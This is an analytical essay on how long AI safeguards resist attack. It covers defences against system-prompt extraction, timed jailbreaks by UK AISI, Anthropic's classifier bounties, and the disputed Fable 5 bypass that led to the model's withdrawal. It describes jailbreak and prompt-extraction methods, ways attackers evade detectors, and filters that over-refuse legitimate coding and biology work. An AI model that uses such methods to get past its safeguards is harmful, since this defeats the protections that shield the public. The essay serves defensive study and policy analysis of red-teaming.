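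The third option is to check the output. Zhang and colleagues blocked any answer that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and their original attack failed completely on the three models they tried. They then changed the attack to instruct the models to disguise their output. The new version still failed against Alpaca-7B, but it recovered about 35% of prompts from a mid-sized model and 72% from the largest Llama 2. More capable models were better at following these instructions, so this kind of filter may become less effective as models improve.

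Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, compared several defences, including their own detector, AdvGuard, which looks for groups of related questions. The table gives their results for one adaptive attack on Qwen 2.5, the model that leaked most without protection.

| Defence | Exact recoveries | Average similarity | What the defence does |
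|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.99 | – |
| Instructions before and after the user's text | 90% | 0.94 | reminds the model of its rules |
| Output filter | 11% | 0.61 | removes prompt text from answers |
| Obfuscation | 0% | 0.22 | rewrites the prompt in a form that is hard to extract |
| PromptKeeper | 0% | 0.22 | replaces answers that seem to leak |
| AdvGuard | 1% | 0.21 | blocks suspicious questions |

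The last three defences performed about equally well here, but AdvGuard has the advantage of working without access to the prompt or the answers. It added 33 milliseconds to the average query and 99 milliseconds or more to the slowest 1%. It handled only about 22 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for simpler detectors.

False positives are probably the bigger problem. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries, though usually less than 1%. In most tests, one query in ten was an attack, far more than a normal service would see. If the real figure were one in 10,000, a million queries would contain 100 attacks. A detector that caught them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real attacks. AdvGuard blocks the rest of a user's session when its main detector fires, so each false alarm could stop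 an honest user's work.

Nayan and colleagues did not test attackers who spread their questions over several accounts. They argue that doing so would make an attack slower and more expensive. But it would also remove the pattern that AdvGuard detects.

### From success rates to lifespans

An experiment covers only the period after an attack begins. At one question every ten seconds, Zhang and colleagues' full list takes less than 18 minutes, but a year might pass before anyone tries it on an obscure product. For an easily extracted prompt, that delay makes up nearly all of the time the prompt stays secret, and none of these studies measured it.

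The wait for an attempt matters less for a famous product or a strong defence. Suppose one determined attempt in ten succeeds, independently of the others. A chatbot's secret will then last about five hours on average if it attracts 50 attempts a day, and ten months if it attracts one a month. Controlled experiments can estimate the success rate, but the number of attempts must come from another source.

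The one-in-ten figure may not apply to real products either. Researchers often use prompts from public collections, which the models may have seen in training and may find easier to repeat. The models can also be old, such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and which Nayan and colleagues included in their 2026 tests. The defences in these experiments stayed the same, whereas Microsoft blocked the first attack on Bing Chat within days. Similarly, a copied classifier's laboratory score doesn't measure how soon retraining the original would make the copy out of date.

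## Timed tests by expert attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays people to break the safeguards of commercial AI models and records how long they take. Its red team looks for a universal jailbreak and then tells the developer what it found. These tests target products that the public uses or soon will, unlike most laboratory experiments.

The attackers specialise in machine-learning security and work with biosecurity experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually answered.

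AISI has published times for biological misuse and cyberattacks, and rougher times for other harmful requests. These times measure how long the experts worked, normally until they had an attack that reliably produced forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. This standard is hard to meet because disguising text to get it past a filter often makes the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for two jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other.

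The measured times don't account for the years of practice and the software that the team brings to each test. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later model's, a roughly 40-fold increase. This comparison used a looser standard for success, which required the model to comply with a high share of the harmful requests but did not require its answers to be accurate.

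The increase partly reflects what attackers already knew. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the later model required a new jailbreak.

The 40-fold ratio is also rough, because it comes from only one test of each model and luck strongly affects how long a search takes. If search times vary as much as waiting times for random events do, a true ratio of only 5 would produce a measured ratio of 40 or more about one time in ten, and a true ratio of 300 would produce one of 40 or less about one time in eight. The later model was still very probably harder to break.

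Xander Davies, the head of AISI's red team, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and gave two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

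The gap between two kinds of request to the same model was therefore almost as large as the gap between models released six months apart. Developers often build extra classifiers for biology alone, which leaves other subjects with weaker protection. AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to block without inconveniencing honest users. Even within a category, some models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

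AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so the times it recorded measure how long safeguards delayed a skilled team. Downloadable models were jailbroken about as quickly as the less well defended commercial ones, since anyone with a copy can disable the separate filters and easily remove the trained refusals.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' spending on defences. A developer therefore can't expect its safeguards to last longer just because its next model is more capable.

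### Results from 2026

By May 2026, the red team had also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star. This is almost certainly the GPT-5.5 test described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which gives the same time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests and that the jailbreak worked on all of them, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

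Six hours is slightly less than the seven in the earlier comparison, but this doesn't mean that safeguards got worse, because the earlier test concerned biology. Harmful requests outside biology had often taken minutes, so six hours may be a good result for cybersecurity, where a filter has to let through a lot of similar but legitimate work.

There is no comparable time for GPT-6 Astra. The six research posts that AISI's red team published between April and November 2026 cover other subjects, such as cheating in evaluations and simulated attacks by the models themselves. AISI spent time attacking Claude Fable 5 but warned against comparing that time with its other results.

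OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against a fixed set of attacks, but an expert can keep searching until one works.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A search that large should remove many of the weaknesses that an outside expert would otherwise find first, but the number of GPU-hours doesn't indicate how long the next expert would need to find a jailbreak.

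### The Constitutional Classifiers bounties

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the best-documented record of any filter of this kind, and the company published their design early. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the filter should allow and block. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes sample requests and answers for each kind, and other programs translate, reword and disguise the samples to add variety.

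Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the main model's answer as it is written and can cut the answer off partway through. Sharma and colleagues published the constitution and the training formula but withheld some details for security. Anthropic also did not release the trained classifiers.

#### A private bounty

Before publication, Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Of 800 applicants, 405 received invitations and an estimated 183 actively took part. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per successful report and described the architecture to participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed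 and let them try once more.

They submitted 113 reports. None included answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions by this standard, but none answered more than five when the researchers required full detail.

Sharma and colleagues drew on usage logs and surveys to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. The researchers acknowledged that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

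However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that refuses so much is harder to bypass. Anthropic then built a more practical version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and used 23.7% more computing. This version blocked over 95% of a large set of machine-generated attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%.

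#### A public challenge

Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public on 3 February 2025, the day it announced its paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, so participants could read the design before they started. The paper reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. All 339 passed the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, so the count probably leaves out people who failed at the start.

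Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, had a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Another had one that was borderline universal, partly because the request had to include pieces of the answer. The other two combined several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000.

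Anthropic noted that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained them.

#### The later versions

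Anthropic kept testing new versions with bounties of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail, and as a universal jailbreak only if it answered all eight. The table shows the times of the people who succeeded.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Time to find |
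|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal only) |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal only) |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Two stages with an internal probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The last version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so its results don't depend on blocking nearly everything. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one discovery. If this version had been exactly as weak as the one in the first row, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed four of the eight questions and the reward structure by then, which makes the versions harder to compare.

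A zero in the table also does not mean that no universal jailbreak existed. Experts working outside the bounty found some against the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. The attack took months to develop.

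The time a successful searcher takes is also a poor measure of the total effort. The person who found the last version's one vulnerability took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, almost 60 times as long. The 30-hour figure is still useful to a developer who wants to know how soon someone will succeed, but an attacker deciding whether to start also needs to know that most people fail.

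Some apparent weaknesses came from software faults rather than the classifiers. In the first bounty, one seemingly universal jailbreak depended on a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Anthropic found similar faults in later rounds. People can stumble on such faults even when the design is secret, and publishing the design doesn't reveal them.

### Did publishing the design matter?

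Constitutional Classifiers held up for five days against hundreds of people who could read how they worked. AISI has broken other systems in minutes, some of them with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. The cases differed in too many other ways to conclude that secrecy adds nothing.

Anthropic focused on a narrow subject and devoted a lot of computing and research to it. AISI's own results suggest that these two factors can account for tenfold or thirtyfold differences even when secrecy is the same. The bounty participants also had to defeat the filter on eight or ten questions, which is harder than getting a single forbidden answer. Most of them were less practised than AISI's team. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found universal jailbreaks when they tested early versions of the same classifiers. AISI doesn't identify the systems it broke in minutes, so outsiders can't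 check whether their designs were secret.

The bounties show that a filter doesn't necessarily collapse once attackers know its general design. The constitution lists the subjects the filter covers, but not the unusual wordings the trained classifiers will miss. Anthropic's own researchers couldn't have listed those wordings either, and had to pay people to look for them. Because the trained classifiers stayed secret, the bounties can't show how the filter would fare if those leaked too.

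### What inside information adds

The best evidence on the value of the remaining secrets comes from joint projects in which companies shared them with government testers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received details of the architecture, reports of known weaknesses, the specific requests the filter should block, and versions of the model with and without protection. They could also see the classifiers' score for each attempt. Anthropic writes that the documents let the testers aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that the live scores sped up their discoveries.

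According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI's testers could read the private reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. OpenAI thinks some of the failures they found would have been much harder for ordinary attackers to find. AISI also says, in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that the companies' confidential tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations.

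Everyone involved believes that inside information makes testers faster, but none of these accounts measures how much. Measuring it would require two equally skilled teams to attack the same filter, with only one given the confidential documents. The companies also have some interest in this belief, because it implies that their products are safer in ordinary use than the test results suggest.

The testers were given documents, scores and immunity from bans, and only some of this help has to do with secrecy in the usual sense. The documents save them the time needed to work out how a system is built. Testers can see from the scores whether a failed attempt came close, which they can't learn from a simple refusal. Because they can't be banned, they can make as many suspicious attempts as they like.

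Of these, the documents about general design may matter least. Participants in the first Anthropic bounty knew the architecture and still found no universal jailbreak. The outside firms that tested Astra knew which stage had blocked each attempt, and they found nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A list of known weaknesses would probably help an attacker much more, since AISI's 10-minute result shows how quickly an expert can use one.

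Seeing a classifier's confidence scores may help attackers more than knowing its architecture. Tramèr and colleagues needed far more queries to copy a classifier when they could not see its scores, and graded feedback also makes a filter easier to get past. A developer who wants to slow attackers down would probably do better to hide the scores than the architecture, and most commercial chatbots already hide them.

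Bans can slow down an attacker who knows everything about the design. By the end of OpenAI's project, developing a universal attack required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag an ordinary user who tried this and eventually ban the account. An attacker with many accounts would last longer, but the project did not test how much longer.

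Sharing secrets with testers also led to repairs. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, helped its team understand the architecture. The team later found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a way of misleading the AI to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Anthropic made a larger repair after one universal jailbreak against its filters, redesigning the system to deal with the whole class of attack. These results support Bellovin and Bush's argument that defenders benefit from learning about flaws, though here only a few trusted people had to know.

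### From expert hours to calendar days

A developer who knows that AISI took seven hours will want to know how long the public would take. Suppose that outsiders need five times as long, or 35 hours, because they lack AISI's inside information and tools. Suppose also that ten people with the necessary skill start on the day of release and each work two hours a day, and that the developer changes nothing. The multiplier, the number of people and their daily hours are all guesses.

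How soon one of the ten people finds a jailbreak depends on how the searching works. If success is mainly luck, so that every hour has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, their hours add up. At two hours a day each, they put in 20 hours a day together and find the first jailbreak after 1.75 days on average. If instead each person must spend the full 35 hours learning how the filter behaves, extra people don't help, and the first jailbreak comes after 17.5 days.

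| Assumptions | Mostly luck | Everyone needs the full time |
|---|---|---|
| 35 hours, ten people | 1.75 days | 17.5 days |
| 7 hours, ten people | 8 hours | 3.5 days |
| 350 hours, ten people | 17.5 days | 175 days |
| 35 hours, one person | 17.5 days | 17.5 days |
| 35 hours, 100 people | 4 hours | 17.5 days |

The same seven-hour test result is therefore compatible with anything from four hours to almost six months. Even this range assumes that skilled people start at once. If none of them start for a month, every figure grows by a month.

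Anthropic's public challenge offers some evidence on which column is more accurate. All four winners finished in the last two of its seven days. If the chance of success had been the same every hour and people had worked equally hard all week, the probability of this would be less than 1%. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, which may have attracted stronger participants, but the probability is still under 3% if only the last five days count. Participants evidently needed time to learn, or to pass the eight levels one by one. A filter's chance of failing can therefore rise from day to day while attackers study it, so a first week without a successful attack is weaker evidence of strength than it seems.

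## Bypasses reported after release and the Fable 5 withdrawal

The public usually first hears of a bypass from a social media post, while hired testers report to the developer. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Within about two days, Pliny the Liberator, who also posted the model's system prompt, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

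### What a 48-hour headline establishes

A headline such as "jailbroken within 48 hours" shows that someone had claimed, by a certain date, to have gotten forbidden text out of a product. To judge the claim, readers also need to know which safeguard failed and whether the text would help an attacker.

Pliny posted screenshots about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a known weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the classifiers, which run separately. The company also said that some of the text did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Some answers may have come from the older Opus 4.8, which receives flagged requests from Fable 5 during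 a conversation.

Both sides may be right. Pliny probably did get past the model's trained refusals, one layer of its protection. Anthropic uses "jailbreak" only for a method that also gets past the classifiers and gives real help with something like a bioweapon. The company searched its recent usage and found no such case, but only Anthropic can read those logs, and it had an obvious interest in the result. A handful of screenshots is also weak evidence, because it can't show that a method works consistently or that the answers are accurate.

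The bug-bounty company 0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model. On the first day, 11 of them worked on Fable 5, according to Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. The same catalogue had produced 91 successes against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The drop probably also overstates the improvement, because the catalogue contains techniques that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a new model to resist those techniques while it remains vulnerable to new ones. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or what each success obtained.

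Pliny had made a similar claim about OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025. Dataconomy (2025) reproduced the post, which listed drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI had reported that the models resisted standard jailbreak tests about as well as its o4-mini. It was also offering $500,000 in a challenge to find new risks, but Pliny posted the claim directly on X. Anyone could download the gpt-oss models and run them without a company's filters, so this claim concerned only the models' trained refusals.

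The most serious of these findings attracted less attention than Pliny's posts. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, and they did not seem to make it less capable.

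| Release | Claimant | Delay | Claimed result | Confirmation | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Pliny | about 1 day | text on drugs, weapons and malware | none known | none known |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny | about 2 days | text on hacking, chemistry and explosives | none known | classifiers not defeated, information already public |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 0DIN | first day | 11 known jailbreaks still worked | none known | none known |
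| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | at most 2 days | software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit | Anthropic and an outside expert read the report | minor, but blocked with a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | before release | universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity | OpenAI reproduced them | fixed the reported attacks |

The delays in the table measure different achievements, so they aren't comparable. AISI's achievement was harder than Pliny's but took a few hours rather than two days, because AISI had privileged access and a practised team.

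### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that use it to defend their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in its first days and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan (2026) for *The week that changed AI*. The sources for Axios' *How Amazon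 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe a more deliberate effort, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies also called.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A senior White House official, quoted by Politico and relayed by IAPP, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

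The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. The public had been able to use the model for less than four days.

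Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended by Tuesday, 16 June, with the controls still in force. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

The withdrawal is a poor measure of how serious the bypass was, because the government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. They had fought in public over military use of Anthropic's models. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were also angry that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns or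 something else" lay behind the order. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers it cited were not written for a model that people use over the internet.

### How much did the bypass give away?

The method was narrow and involved defensive security work. The Amazon researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited.

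Administration officials argued that this unlocked dangerous abilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the same flaw in the filter matters more when the model behind it is stronger. Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

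Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a product for one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to catch attackers by monitoring, which is why it had begun retaining Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. No tester had found a universal jailbreak.

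AISI's team has broken every system it tested, which supports the first part of Anthropic's argument. But the argument doesn't rebut the government's, because a narrow bypass could still be dangerous if it gave access to something only Fable 5 can do. The central question in the dispute was therefore whether the Amazon method had reached the model's exceptional abilities or only its ordinary ones.

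In later tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. It also asked eight models for the exploit demonstration, and all of them produced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that an attacker would have gained nothing from these particular answers.

The published comparison is weaker evidence about the method. Some of the code contained flaws that were already public, and the researchers had planted others. Almost any capable model can find an easy flaw, so a test on easy flaws can't show whether the method would also have got Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. That would require a test on code with very hard flaws, and the public accounts don't describe one. Anthropic states that the method exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, which may well be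 right, but the comparison does not prove it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had used the model as defenders do every day, to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She did not consider this a bypass. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any filter that stopped it would also make the model worse at defence.

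About 100 other security professionals agreed with her in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. According to the letter, quoted by Kahn (2026) in Fortune, Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". That is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, and it is in tension with the company's description of Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. The signatories are credible on what defenders need, but they had not seen the report and had little more information about it than the public did.

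### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's involvement and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the answer may contain some information but too little to help an attacker. What those answers contain matters because attackers can try repeatedly, and a classifier that misses 1% of independent attempts has an even chance of letting at least one through in 69 tries. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

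Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This endorsement of the old filter is striking because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but Anthropic benefits from the finding it reported.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A hypothetical filter shows why the two go together. It scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful requests score 70 or more. A developer who wanted to avoid blocking harmless requests would block only scores of 70 and above. But if someone finds a disguise that lowers any score by 20 points, a harmful request that used to score 75 will score 55 and get through.

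If the developer blocks from 40 upwards instead, the filter still stops that request. The disguise now works only for requests that originally scored between 40 and 60, and none of those is harmful. Anthropic calls the band from 40 to 70 the *safety margin*. The filter also blocks honest users' requests that fall inside this band. A disguise that lowers scores by 40 points would still get requests that originally scored up to 80 past the filter, including some harmful ones.

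Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company says the Amazon method and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June reached only into the margin or slightly beyond it. The repair therefore blocked work that Anthropic considered unlikely to be dangerous.

Moussouris's prediction was half right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but doing so hindered defenders, as she had said it would. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders who trip the new filter get the weaker Opus 4.8, while attackers can use foreign models that have no such filter. She also pointed out that whether the model refuses a request probably leaks information about what triggers the filter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restricted in coding after its return, and that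 it refused basic biology questions. Neither account measures how many legitimate requests the change affected.

### Publishing what the filter blocks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to do, in four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | writing ransomware | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits | block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
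| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing known flaws | allow |

The list only partly supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute. Finding flaws that weaker models can also find is classed as low-risk, which fits Anthropic's description of the Amazon method as a borderline case. But exploit development is classed as high-risk, and Anthropic writes that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one demonstration in Amazon's report arguably belongs in the high-risk category, even if eight other models could have written it.

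The line between the two middle categories is also hard for a filter to apply. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find and allow the rest. But the same request can lead to either, depending on the code the user supplies, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until something has found it. A filter that also checks the model's answer has a better chance of telling them apart, but it still depends on an estimate of what other companies' models could have done, which will go out of date whenever someone releases a better model.

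Attackers probably learn little from the list that they couldn't have guessed, as with the constitution Anthropic published earlier. The list is more useful to honest users, because a programmer whose debugging request triggers a block can now tell that the block was probably a mistake.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had argued about severity without any agreed way to measure it. In the same publication, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

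- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the points to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

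Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon method would presumably also score CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. The officials who ordered the withdrawal would have rejected the zero for capability gain. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but it does make clear which score is in dispute.

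A jailbreak's severity depends partly on its discoverability. A technique gets full points for discoverability if it is already public, and none if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The reasoning is that a jailbreak known only to one honest researcher can't yet hurt anybody, but thousands of people can have it within hours if it is posted on social media. Publishing a technique can therefore raise its severity overnight, even though the model hasn't changed.

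This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it treats confidentiality as more reliable than it is. If one team found a technique in two days, another may find it next week, even if the first team promised to keep it private. The draft partly allows for this by giving full points to anything so easy to find that it might as well be public. But a simple technique that its finder reports privately then qualifies for both full points and none. Amazon's method is an example, because it was simple and the researchers took it to Anthropic first.

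The scale also gives a developer a reason to keep reporters quiet, because its product's flaws get a lower official severity when reporters keep them confidential. Anthropic's rule that the final level can't be lower than the provisional one doesn't prevent this, because confidentiality lowers the provisional level itself.

### Where private reports go

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting the model's cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but submissions are unpaid. Participants can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) consider the programme much more open than usual. They attribute this openness to political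 pressure, because Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks still bars participants from disclosing even flaws the company has fixed.

They found the rest of the industry harder to deal with. OpenAI also runs bounties under non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He reports that even these developers dispute the severity of findings and promise no action. Both men work in the field they want developers to open up and pay for, but their descriptions of each company's rules are specific enough to check.

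They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, tell every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited time. Computer security has had such a body since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that body, though developers don't have to respond.

Private reporting of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks worked about as well as it currently does. AISI took its findings to OpenAI before the release. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks, added protections against them, and disclosed in the system card that they existed. The details stayed private. Some close variants may still have worked after the launch, because the fixes covered only specific attacks, but there is no public evidence either way. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still citing GPT-5.6 as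 the latest advanced model with a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after its testers had found several universal jailbreaks, while the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a narrow one. Timing explains some of the difference, because OpenAI could fix problems before release. Even so, the severity of the jailbreaks seems unlikely to have decided both outcomes.

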